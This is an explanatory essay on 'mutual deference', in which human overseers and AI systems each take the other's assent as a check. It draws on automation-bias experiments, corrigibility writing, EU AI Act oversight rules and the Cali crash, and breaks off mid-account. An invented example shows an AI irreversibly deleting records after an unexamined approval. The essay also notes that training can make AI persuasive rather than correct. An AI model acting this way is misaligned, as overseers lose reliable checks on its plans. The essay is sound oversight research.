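# Mutual deference between human overseers and AI: how a plan can be approved without being checked

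## How a plan can be approved by everyone and checked by no one

Mutual deference is a failure of oversight in which a human overseer and an AI each take the other's agreement as evidence that a plan is sound, and neither examines the plan. It can arise wherever an automated system needs approval from a person, the overseer, before it acts. For example, a coding agent may need a developer's permission to run a command, and hospital software may need a clinician to confirm an order. Designers add the approval step so that a flawed plan has to get past two checks, but under mutual deference it may not be checked at all.

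Suppose a company tells its AI to move customer records to a new database and then delete the old one. The AI drafts a plan but overlooks an archive of invoices, so the copying step leaves it out. The overseer has approved forty of this AI's plans without trouble, and skims the summary before approving this one. The AI has no firm information on whether the copy will be complete, but it was built to defer to the overseer's judgment, so it treats the approval as evidence that nothing is missing and proceeds. The last step destroys the invoices. Comparing the contents of the old database with the list of things to copy would have taken a few minutes.

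This is a mutual deference loop. The overseer trusts the plan because the AI proposed it, and the AI trusts the plan because the overseer approved it, but neither reason is based on the invoices.

### Automation bias and complacency

Researchers have long studied the overseer's half of the loop as automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or on the lack of a warning from it, without weighing other available evidence. This bias leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows a machine's wrong advice although available evidence contradicts it, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. An approval step tends to blur the distinction. The overseer in the example approved a bad plan and also missed the archive because the summary gave no warning about it.

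Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form of the bias from a strong one by what the person does with contrary evidence. In the weak form, the person never consults the available evidence. The paper likens this to negligence and notes that it overlaps with complacency, which human-factors researchers define as detecting malfunctions less well under automation than under manual control. In the strong form, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. This involves what the paper calls epistemic deference, which means treating another agent's judgment as more credible than one's own simply because it comes from that agent.

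Some readers will doubt that the strong form exists, because a person who is unsure and follows a usually reliable machine may just be acting sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues answer with the example of a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then defers to a scoring system that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data contain too few people with irregular gig-economy incomes like this applicant's. General trust in the system is then a poor reason to follow it in this case, however unsure the officer feels. Jovchevski and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which players decided whether to cooperate with a stranger. Among players who had judged the stranger very likely to let them down, 6% cooperated without advice and 44% did so when advice labelled as coming from an AI encouraged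 it. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. So people do sometimes act against their own assessment because advice is labelled as an AI's, at least when the stakes are those of a laboratory game.

Both forms require that the overseer could have checked the evidence. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias when the workload or the system's design puts the contrary evidence out of practical reach, an exception that matters for approval steps. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details, and argues that evaluators should measure what overseers detect rather than whether an approval button exists. The invoices in the database example are lost whatever the cause, but if the summary never listed what the AI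 would copy, the overseer's error was due more to missing information than to bias.

Trusting a machine can also be reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends accepting an AI's recommendations by default once the AI has demonstrated its reliability, with people ready to override it when evidence emerges that it is wrong or working outside its domain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* goes much further and treats handing nearly all safety work and strategic decisions to AIs as one of the main strategies for managing AI risk. In both, deference is a deliberate policy. But default acceptance has a weakness, because someone has to produce the evidence for an override, usually by examining a plan that looks fine.

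### Corrigible AI and two kinds of deference

The AI's side of this mutual deference comes from work on corrigibility. A corrigible AI accepts correction, changes and shutdown from its principal, the person or group its designers built it to obey, and helps the principal find its flaws. In most of this section, the principal is also the overseer. Paul Christiano's 2017 essay *Corrigibility* uses the word in this broad sense, saying that the AI should help people work out whether they built the right AI, keep them informed about its behaviour and leave them in effective control. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025), where "FMs" are foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind today's AI systems, lists both unconditional deference and active transparency as requirements. These conflict here because transparency should reveal doubts about a plan, while some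 kinds of deference may eliminate them.

Deference in action means doing what the other party decides, whatever one believes about it. Deference in belief means taking the other party's assent as evidence that the plan is sound. For an AI, "belief" need only mean the estimate on which its next steps depend. Both people and machines can easily defer in one way without the other. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers deferred in action but not in belief. They did not think risk-assessment software especially reliable, but preferred to use it because it lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

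Proposals for corrigible AI fall on both sides of this line. Christiano describes deference in action. His AI switches off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers it, and he says explicitly that new evidence is not the reason. *Corrigibility Via Thought-Process Deference* sketches a design of the other kind. Its AI starts from a strong presumption that its own reasoning is bad and receives summaries of its own thinking, but only a channel with humans at the other end can give it evidence that the reasoning is valid. The purpose is to stop a flawed AI from talking itself into confidence. But an approval that nobody thought about arrives through the same channel as a careful one, and the AI has no other source to check it against.

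An AI can defer to others in what it believes without anyone having designed it to. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies the vocabulary of automation bias to language models, and tests whether a model that audits code for security holes relies too much on a scanning tool's assurances. That study concerns deference to software, whereas the loop of mutual deference requires an AI to defer to a person in the same way.

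This failure requires both the AI and the overseer to treat the other's acceptance of a plan as evidence that it is sound. Suppose the AI instead defers only in action. It carries out the plan because the overseer decided, but the approval doesn't change its estimate of the copying step. If it also has to be transparent, it will tell the overseer about its doubt before it deletes anything. Now suppose the overseer defers only in action, because company policy is to accept the AI's plans. The overseer still has doubts and can raise them with a colleague or an auditor. Flawed plans go ahead in both cases, but somebody still has the information that would stop the next one.

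The loop has three conditions: an approval step signals each party's assent to the other, each treats the other's proposal or approval as evidence that the plan is sound, and each therefore examines the plan less than it otherwise would. Two misreadings sustain the loop. An AI built to defer may submit a rough plan for the overseer to check, but an overseer who trusts the AI assumes it has already checked the plan. The overseer then approves the plan, meaning only that they have no objection, and the AI assumes they examined it.

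The boundary between mistaken beliefs and weak incentives is not perfectly sharp. An overseer who has to accept every plan has little reason to look for flaws, and may stop looking without ever coming to trust the AI. Weak incentives to check, which game-theoretic models of oversight make explicit, can lead to plans being approved unchecked even when nobody holds a mistaken belief.

### Failures that resemble the loop

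An AI that obeys an order it has recognised as bad is a different problem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, says deference may extend to decisions the AI believes it understands better than the person it defers to, and warns that too much deference could be catastrophic. Its example is an AI in charge of a city's electrical grid that lets a single person decide to shut it down, after which many people might suffer or die. If the AI foresaw those deaths, its check of the order worked, but it lacked permission to refuse or a second person to appeal to. The essay *Unconditional Corrigibility Is Dangerous* raises the same worry about a fully obedient AI that serves a dictator and carries out the dictator's orders whether or not they are good for anyone else. More careful checking would not prevent this, because the dictator wants the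 plan as it stands.

Manipulation also differs from the loop, because a manipulative AI corrupts the evidence the overseer sees, whereas in the loop both parties are honest. A monitor looking for deception in the AI's reasoning would find none, and an overseer who read that reasoning might be reassured. Some cases fall between the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, describes an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Such training can produce plans that win approval easily, even when the AI doesn't aim to mislead, and easy approval reinforces the loop.

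Some automation, such as an autopilot or the controller of a chemical plant, acts without an approval step, while a person watches and may intervene. Automation bias is common in this setting, especially errors of omission. But the machine receives no approval that it could treat as evidence of a check, so deference runs only from the human to the machine.

### What the loop costs, in invented numbers

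Suppose that 5% of an AI's plans are flawed and that the AI has a catch rate of 80%, meaning that it stops 80% of the flawed plans when it reviews its drafts. Suppose that the overseer then checks the remaining plans with a catch rate of 60%. Suppose also that the overseer's check is independent, meaning that its result does not depend on what the AI concluded, and that neither of them ever rejects a sound plan. Out of 10,000 plans, 500 are flawed. The AI stops 400 of these and the overseer stops 60 of the other 100, so 40 flawed plans, or 0.4% of all plans, go ahead.

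If relying on each other lowers the AI's catch rate to 20% and the overseer's to 10%, the AI stops 100 of the 500 flawed plans and the overseer stops 40 of the remaining 400. The other 360 go ahead, which is 3.6% of all plans and nine times as many as before.

If a share *p* of plans is flawed, and the AI and the overseer catch flaws at rates *a* and *h*, the share of plans that go ahead flawed is *p*(1 − *a*)(1 − *h*). The AI now misses 80% of flaws instead of 20%, a factor of 4, and the overseer misses 90% instead of 40%, a factor of 2.25. Multiplied together, these factors give the ninefold increase.

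| Who relies on the other | AI's catch rate | Overseer's catch rate | Plans that go ahead flawed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 80% | 60% | 0.4% |
| Overseer only | 80% | 10% | 0.9% |
| AI only | 20% | 60% | 1.6% |
| Both | 20% | 10% | 3.6% |

With a careful AI and no overseer, 1% of plans would go through with flaws, and with a careful overseer and an AI that checked nothing, 2% would. On these numbers, an AI and an overseer that each rely on the other to check do worse than either would alone.

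The two checks need to be independent even when both the overseer and the AI work hard. If the AI has already caught every flaw that the overseer can spot, the overseer's check adds nothing, and 1% of plans go ahead flawed instead of 0.4%. An overseer who reads the AI's own explanation before looking at the plan may move closer to this case while working just as hard.

The same numbers show how each party can misjudge the risk. When an overseer who catches 60% of flaws approves a plan that had a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance drops to about 2.1%. When the overseer catches only 10%, it drops only to about 4.5%. An AI that mistakes the second kind of approval for the first will estimate the risk at less than half its true level. The overseer can make a larger error. A proposal has about a 1% chance of being flawed if the AI has caught 80% of its flaws, and about 4% if the AI has caught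 20%, so an overseer who mistakes the second kind of proposal for the first underestimates the risk by a factor of about four. Someone who believes the chance is 1% can reasonably decide that the plan needs no more than a glance. Each party is right to lower its estimate of the risk when the other has really checked the plan, but goes wrong when it credits a check that did not happen.

Experience corrects this slowly. Even in the loop, an overseer has a 48% chance of seeing twenty plans in a row without a flawed one going ahead, and will naturally take such a run as proof that the arrangement works. Some flaws also take months to show. All the rates here are assumptions, though researchers have measured a catch rate for developers who approve coding agents' actions.

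### Where the idea comes from

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described the human half of this problem, drawing mainly on industrial process control. Engineers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to monitor whether it is doing the job well. Bainbridge saw two obstacles. The operator needs special training or special displays to know what correct behaviour would look like at each moment. And where a computer decides faster than a person, and weighs more factors by more exact criteria, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. But if the designers brought in the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no adequate standard to judge by. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an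 impossible task".

Overseers can also stop paying attention. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. She added that operators will not monitor a system effectively after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They can also click an approval button without noticing what they are approving.

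Part of Bainbridge's argument is weaker when an AI submits a plan and waits, because the overseer has time that Bainbridge's operator did not. The overseer may still lack the competence to check the plan, or may stop paying close attention after a long run of good results. For cases where people must monitor the details, Bainbridge suggested that the computer make decisions using methods and at a pace they can follow, even if that is less efficient. The paper does not cover an AI's deference to its overseer, since a process controller of 1983 was not designed to use the operator's silence as information.

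Research on AI deferring to humans came later, with the idea of corrigibility. Christiano credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky and the name to Robert Miles. The main fear was that an AI would resist correction, so much of the work asks how to make an AI defer to its overseer. An overseer who approves a plan without checking it is a secondary concern at most.

A third source is the notion of passive loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the first full edition of the expert review, uses the term for cases where people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or stop overseeing systems because they strongly trust them and nobody requires oversight. The report bases this concern partly on research into automation bias, and contrasts it with active loss of control, in which AI systems behave in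 ways that undermine human control. It also says that passive scenarios have received particularly little study. The 2026 edition's section on loss of control focuses on the active kind and sets the passive kind aside in a footnote, though the edition notes elsewhere that evidence of automation bias with generative AI has accumulated.

Passive loss of control is broader than mutual deference because it does not require an AI that defers to anyone. The mutual deference loop is also odder, because the overseer still has a duty to approve plans and performs it every time, so an auditor who counted approvals would find none missing.

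Other recent papers address something close to one half of the problem or the other. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, call automation bias the downside of keeping a human in the loop, and study it through Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defence. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), a hazard analysis, reduces roughly 250 ways for control to fail to about 30 general ones. One is a controller who grows overconfident from past performance and stops scrutinising outputs.

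No earlier work seems to describe the whole loop, so it has to be assembled from these separate literatures. The closest formal model is probably the one in *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which explicitly addresses passive loss of control. At each step an AI either acts or asks, while a human either trusts or oversees. If the AI asks and the human trusts, the AI's proposed action runs as if the AI had never asked. The model includes this empty approval but not the AI's inference from it, because the policy that generates the proposals is fixed and doesn't learn from the human's answer.

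## Flight-simulator experiments on pilots who trust the computer

Psychologists have measured how much less carefully people check for problems when a computer is also monitoring. In the 1990s Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, planted errors in the automation of simulated flights and recorded how people responded. Other instruments always showed the correct information. The computers did not defer to anyone, so the results cover only the human side of mutual deference. But one experiment compared pairs of people with individuals, which tests whether a second party adds a check.

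### Airline pilots and a false engine fire

In the 1998 study *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had 25 airline pilots fly alone in a simulator. All were used to "glass" cockpits, in which computer screens replace most of the dials. During the flights, the automation failed three times without warning. It loaded an altitude instruction incorrectly, made a heading change incorrectly, and set the wrong radio frequency. The pilots could have spotted each failure on their displays, but they missed about 55% of the failures.

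The simulator also produced a false alarm, in which the system that alerts crews to engine faults gave a fire warning that no other instrument supported. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), a trade-press account, the experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators of an engine fire were available. Almost all the pilots shut down the engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

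The pilots therefore knew the right rule but broke it. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots tended to remember signs of fire that had never appeared. This is a problem for anyone who audits approvals by asking overseers whether they checked, because an honest overseer may mistakenly say yes.

In the questionnaire, the pilots rejected a possible justification for shutting down the engine on weak evidence, which is that an airliner can fly with one engine out but a real fire can destroy it. A bigger weakness of the study is that no comparison group flew without the automation, so it cannot show how many of the errors the automation caused. Aviation Today describes a separate study with a comparison, in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, against 75% of crews with equipment that sensed the aircraft's state automatically.

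### Students with and without an automated aid

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a cleaner test. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target. They also pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a point on a map, and other buttons whenever a gauge went into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always right.

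Each student faced 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and a wrong prompt for another six.

| Result | With the aid | Without the aid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed events when the aid gave no prompt (6 events) | 41% | 3% |
| Followed a wrong prompt (6 events) | 65% | Not applicable |
| Responded correctly when the aid was right (88 events) | 94% | 82% |
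| Responded correctly overall (100 events) | 89% | 84% |

The 3% miss rate is a little too low, because on the six unprompted events any button press counted as noticing, even a press of the wrong button, whereas the 88 ordinary events required the right one. But both groups were scored the same way, so the gap between 41% and 3% is real. Unlike the students without an aid, many of those who had one were not watching the gauges.

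The aid still helped on balance. If every event mattered equally and people kept relying on the aid to the same degree, it would have done more good than harm as long as it failed on fewer than about one in five events. But some events matter more than others, so an aid that handles routine cases well and fails on dangerous ones can raise the average score and still make the system less safe.

The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, so excessive faith in it does not explain their errors. It prompted them correctly about 94% of the time, but they estimated 81% or 82%. They still followed most of its wrong prompts, even though a glance at a gauge would have exposed the mistake. Evidently, general doubt about a machine does not lead people to check a particular prompt.

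Handing over responsibility seems to matter more. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds, with correlations of 0.44 for omission and 0.66 for commission. Those who thought the aid often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors. Distrust might protect people, but students who caught more wrong instructions would also have counted more of them.

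### Does a second person add a check?

Skitka then tested whether a second person would catch what the first missed. Earlier psychology research gave reasons to expect either result. People often perform better on familiar tasks when others are present, but they also slack off in groups. In a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen as they did alone.

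The 144 students formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the display and also did multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. Each crew had six chances to miss an event that the aid had not announced and six chances to follow a wrong prompt.

On average, crews made 1.85 errors of omission (31% of the possible number) and 3.25 errors of commission (54%). Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), published in a journal of aviation psychology, reports the same finding.

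An experiment can find no difference because it was too small, so it helps to work out what two independent checks would have achieved. If each person misses an event 31% of the time, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss it only about 10% of the time. Pairs would then have made about 0.6 errors of omission instead of 1.85. With 48 crews of each kind and the spread of scores that Skitka reports, a gap that large would very probably have shown up, though a small benefit could have gone unnoticed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the second student did not amount to a second independent check, but weaker evidence that adding one had no benefit at all.

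There are at least three possible reasons. Both students had the same aid, so a missing alert could mislead them both. Each could also rely on the other to watch, and the multiplication problems took up some of the co-pilot's attention. The experiment does not separate these causes. An AI's summary of its own plan can mislead an overseer in the same way as the shared aid.

Airline crews, unlike students who have just met, are trained to monitor and challenge each other. In 2001, Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell therefore published a similar study of professional two-person crews. The crews made errors at rates like those of the solo pilots tested earlier, although this study had no solo group of its own. Most crews did not check the false fire alarm against the other indicators. The two crews that left the engine running had both noticed that no other indicator supported the alarm.

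### Instructions, training and accountability

The experiment with pairs also tested three ways of preparing people. Skitka told one group of students that they could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told another that they must. Skitka gave a third group the same order to verify, told them that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, and explained what errors of omission and commission are and how to avoid them. Half the students in each group also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every prompt.

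None of these measures reduced errors of omission, and the on-screen reminder did not reduce errors of commission either. Students who had to verify made an average of 3.31 errors of commission out of six, against 3.84 for those who could verify but did not have to, a difference that could be due to chance. Students who had learned about the bias made 2.59, about a third fewer than the group with ordinary training, but they still followed 43% of the wrong prompts.

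Training probably helped with only one kind of error because a wrong prompt appears at a definite moment and gives a person who has been warned something specific to check. When the aid misses an event, no prompt appears, so the person has to keep scanning every instrument, and knowing about the bias does not make this less tiring. Similarly, training might help an overseer question a doubtful step in an AI's plan, but it is less likely to help them notice a step that the AI left out, such as copying the archive of invoices.

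In the 2001 study of airline crews, neither training about automation bias nor prompts to verify had any effect. The limited positive result comes only from students who did the task immediately after the training, so it is weak evidence of how long the effect would last in a job.

The evidence on accountability is also mixed. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect in the experiment by Mosier and colleagues. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. They may just have been more careful people. In an experiment that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 2000, students made fewer errors when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The results may differ because airline pilots already feel responsible for the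 aircraft, so an experimenter's demand adds little. If so, accountability would help most where overseers feel that approving plans is a formality.

### Attention, workload and a long run of good results

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey drew this research together in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that attention is central to both. When several tasks compete, people shift attention from the one the machine seems to be handling to the others. Usually nothing goes wrong, so they learn that looking away is safe and do it more. The review likens this to learned carelessness.

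In an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people performed two tasks by hand while an automated system checked for engine faults, and they had to catch any faults it missed. They caught about a third of the missed faults when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. When monitoring the system was their only task, they did it well. Constant reliability therefore made people worse at noticing the system's failures, but only when they had other work to do, as most overseers do.

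Some researchers object that this is not a bias. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh argued in 2000 that people should check a system only as often as its reliability warrants. That is reasonable where checking takes a lot of effort and failures are minor. But an overseer who follows this policy will almost never check a system that rarely fails, and so will miss nearly every failure. Anyone who adopts the policy should not count the overseer as a safeguard.

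Skitka tested whether attention explains errors of commission by using a task that didn't require attention. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the story, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average was 0.01, which shows no overall preference for automation, although some individuals leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges. When the two sources differed in reliability, most students followed the more reliable one.

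This suggests that people in the simulator mostly failed to look at the gauges, rather than looking and then overruling them. The results fit Jovchevski and colleagues' weak form of automation bias, in which a person never consults the evidence, better than their strong form. The evidence is indirect, though, because a written story removes the time pressure and competing tasks of a flight. People can also miss evidence they look at. In a 2008 experiment by Manzey and colleagues, some people opened the right display without taking in what it showed, and those who avoided a commission error spent longer on the contradictory information than those who made one.

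Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners show these effects, that practice alone does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with the student experiment, where training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it. Mosier, Fischer and Orasanu (2012), in *Addressing the Challenges in NextGen Decision Making*, suggest one reason why expertise gives so little protection. Experienced pilots recognise familiar patterns quickly, which helps when they judge the weather from the clouds ahead. But data on electronic displays require slower, step-by-step comparison, and an expert's shortcuts may then do harm.

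### When people distrust the machine

People sometimes reject a machine's advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants stake their pay on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Frequent false alarms can have a similar effect. In studies by Dixon and Wickens, people monitoring simulated drones began to ignore an aid that raised too many, and so missed real failures.

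Logg, Minson and Moore reported in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary participants gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Experienced forecasters gave the algorithm's advice less weight and were less accurate as a result. Expertise therefore does not have a consistent effect, since professional pilots relied too much on a cockpit alert.

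Whether people see the machine fail explains much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues showed participants the model's errors one after another, whereas a pilot in the simulator who missed a wrong radio frequency could carry on without learning of it. Approval steps for AI plans can resemble either case. If bad plans fail quickly and visibly, overseers may become too suspicious and reject good ones. The mutual deference loop is more likely where failures are rare or come to light long after approval. The aversion studies therefore limit how widely the simulator results apply, but offer little reassurance about the cases where the loop is most dangerous.

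### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Providers must supply these systems in a form that lets overseers remain aware of automation bias, understand the systems' limits, disregard or override their output, and stop them.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date for most listed high-risk uses, and August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the dates that apply depend on the outcome of that amendment.

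Skitka taught some students about the bias, which is close to making overseers aware of it. On that evidence, awareness may help overseers resist some wrong recommendations, but it will not help them notice what the system failed to flag. The results from airline crews are less encouraging even for wrong recommendations. Experiencing failures may work better than being told about the bias. In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, people who had met a few failures of a diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, although this did not remove the risk entirely. An organisation could do something similar by planting errors in the plans its overseers review.

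Article 14 asks for more than awareness of automation bias. It also asks that overseers be able to interpret and override a system's output, which makes them better able to check it. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat automation bias as a problem of technical design and organisation as well as of the individual user. An overseer who has two minutes per plan and cannot see the underlying data can be fully aware of the bias and still be unable to act on that awareness.

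For certain systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to separately verify and confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The experiments with pairs suggest that the separation is important. Two people who look at the same match together, each knowing that the other is also checking, are in much the same position as Skitka's pilot and co-pilot. The rule is more likely to produce two checks if each person examines the images alone and records a judgment before learning the other's.

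## The Cali air crash of 1995

On the night of 20 December 1995, American Airlines Flight 965 hit a mountain while descending towards Cali in Colombia, and 159 of the 163 people aboard died. In the seven minutes before the crash, an air traffic controller twice answered "affirmative" to a route that the controller and the captain understood differently. One of the pilots also confirmed a course in the flight computer that led away from the airport. The accident comes closer to mutual deference than the simulator experiments, which tested people who relied on a machine, because the crew and the controller at Cali also relied on each other.

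### The first "affirmative"

Colombia's aviation authority, Aeronautica Civil, investigated the accident and published its findings in the *AA965 Cali Accident Report* (1996). The Boeing 757 left Miami at 18:35, almost two hours late. The captain had flown to Cali 13 times, but the first officer, who was flying the aircraft, had never been there. The airport lies in a long valley that runs north to south between mountains of up to 14,000 feet. Its controller had no radar and relied on crews to report their positions.

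An aircraft arriving from the north passes two radio beacons: Tulua, 33 nautical miles (about 61 km) before the airport, and then Rozo, less than three miles from the runway. A third beacon, Cali, is south of the airport. The crew had planned to fly past the airport to the Cali beacon, turn round, and land towards the north.

At 21:34:59, when the flight was 63 miles from the Cali beacon, the controller cleared it to Cali and asked the captain to report passing Tulua. The controller meant a route through Tulua. The captain read the clearance back as "direct to" Cali, repeated the instruction to report Tulua, and asked whether that was all correct. The controller answered "affirmative".

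The captain entered the direct route in the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a list of points. In this version of the software, choosing a direct route deleted every point between the aircraft and its destination. Tulua therefore disappeared from the route on the pilots' screens, although they still had to report passing it.

The controller's approval did not cause this entry. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Boeing 757 CFIT Accident at Cali, Colombia, Becomes Focus of Lessons Learned* (1998), the aircraft began to turn towards Cali at 21:35:09, before the controller had finished giving the clearance and five seconds before the captain began to read it back. (CFIT, "controlled flight into terrain", means that a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.) By the time the turn began, a "negative" from the controller could only have prompted the captain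 to undo the change.

### The runway change and the letter R

At 21:36:31 the controller offered the crew an approach straight in from the north to runway 19, the same runway in the opposite direction. This would save time, and the captain had already asked the first officer to keep the speed up, apparently so that the delay would not cut into the flight attendants' rest. The pilots decided in four seconds. "We'll have to scramble to get down," the first officer said. "We can do it."

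The controller cleared them to follow a published route called Rozo 1 and again asked for a report at Tulua. Rozo 1 begins at Tulua and only later reaches Rozo. *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which assisted the Colombian investigation, states that most such routes are named after the point where they begin. The crew may therefore have thought that the route started at Rozo.

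At 21:37:29 the captain asked to go direct to Rozo and then do the Rozo arrival. Taken literally, this meant flying almost to the runway, going back to the start of the arrival route, and flying it from there. The controller replied "affirmative", then told the crew to take Rozo 1, a different route from the one the captain had requested. A few seconds later the controller asked yet again for a report at Tulua.

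At about the same time, one of the pilots typed "R" into the computer, because the approach chart identified Rozo by that letter. The computer displayed 12 beacons called R, with the nearest first. Romeo, near Bogotá and about 132 miles to the east-northeast, was at the top. Rozo was not on the list. The pilot selected Romeo and pressed the execute key. Aeronautica Civil left open which pilot did this, while the Flight Safety Foundation attributed it to the captain. The aircraft began to turn left at 21:37:43, seven seconds after the controller's reply began, so the pilot probably pressed the key before the controller finished the sentence.

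The left turn lasted 98 seconds and took the aircraft almost due east, still descending. More than a minute into the turn, the first officer asked where they were, then began to turn back to the right. The captain kept trying to find Tulua, which was already behind them. At 21:40:01 the captain told the controller that they were 38 miles north of Cali, and asked whether to go to Tulua and then follow the Rozo route. An aircraft on course would already have passed Tulua at that distance. The controller replied that they could use runway 19, and asked for their altitude and distance. They were at 10,000 feet and 37 miles out.

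The pilots agreed to head for a line extending from the runway, but they had left the valley and high ground was now in the way. At 21:41:15 an automatic terrain warning sounded. The crew applied full power and pulled up, but did not retract the speedbrakes, panels on the wings that they had raised to descend faster. Thirteen seconds later the recording ended as the aircraft hit trees near the top of a ridge, at about 8,900 feet. Five passengers survived the impact, but one died in hospital.

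### What the pilots had to confirm

Jeppesen Sanderson supplied both the computer's database and the paper chart, but Rozo had a different identifier in each. Colombia had assigned the letter R, and the same radio frequency, to both Rozo and Romeo. The industry standard for databases did not allow two such beacons in one country to share an identifier, so Jeppesen gave R to Romeo, because Bogotá was the larger city, and stored Rozo under its full name. A pilot had to type all four letters to select Rozo, and Aeronautica Civil concluded that the crew did not know this. Picking the first R was a natural mistake, because the nearest beacon comes first and is usually the right one.

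American Airlines required a pilot changing course to verify the beacon's coordinates and then get the other pilot's approval before executing the change. Comparing coordinates with the chart takes time, and the NTSB considered the map display an easier and more reliable check. Before a pilot pressed the execute key, the map showed the proposed course as a white dashed line. When investigators repeated the entry in a Boeing simulator, the line ran off the map towards the east-northeast. On Flight 965, it would have shown a left turn of 110 degrees, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, when the airport was almost straight ahead.

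This confirmation step was better than the one in the invented database example, because the screen showed what the aircraft was about to do, and a careful glance would probably have exposed the mistake. The pilots' failure to look fits the weak form of automation bias. They were very busy, but the map was in front of them and they could still have checked it.

The lack of approval from the first officer also mattered, because he was reading the approach chart and apparently did not notice the turn for about a minute. Asking him might not have helped, though, since two-person crews in the simulator experiments made errors at about the same rate as people working alone. He was also relying on the captain's experience of Cali. Aeronautica Civil listed this reliance among the reasons neither pilot noticed how close the mountains were.

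Once a pilot confirmed the course, the computer flew it without checking it against the terrain. Its displays showed beacons and routes but no mountains. The separate warning system measured the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and height above the ground directly below, so it could not detect a ridge further ahead.

The crew had good reasons to trust the computer. Its course line was accurate enough to be pilots' main means of navigation, and their training had dealt mostly with complete failures, such as a dead screen. When a working display made no sense, the likely explanation was that they had entered something wrongly, so they had reason to keep trying. In 1992 a Thai Airways crew had flown into a mountain near Kathmandu after making the same kind of mistake. American had used that accident in a training course for more than 95% of its pilots, and had begun telling them to turn to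 their charts when the computer confused them. Aeronautica Civil thought the crew of Flight 965 had probably taken this training, but were too busy with the computer to see the resemblance.

### The controller's doubts

In a first interview, the controller told investigators that there had been no language difficulties. In a second, investigators asked about the difference in native languages, and the controller said that the crew's request to go to Tulua from 38 miles north of Cali had made no sense. The controller said they would have told a Spanish-speaking crew this and asked more detailed questions about the route, but did not know enough English to do so. Instead, the controller restated the clearance and asked for the plane's position.

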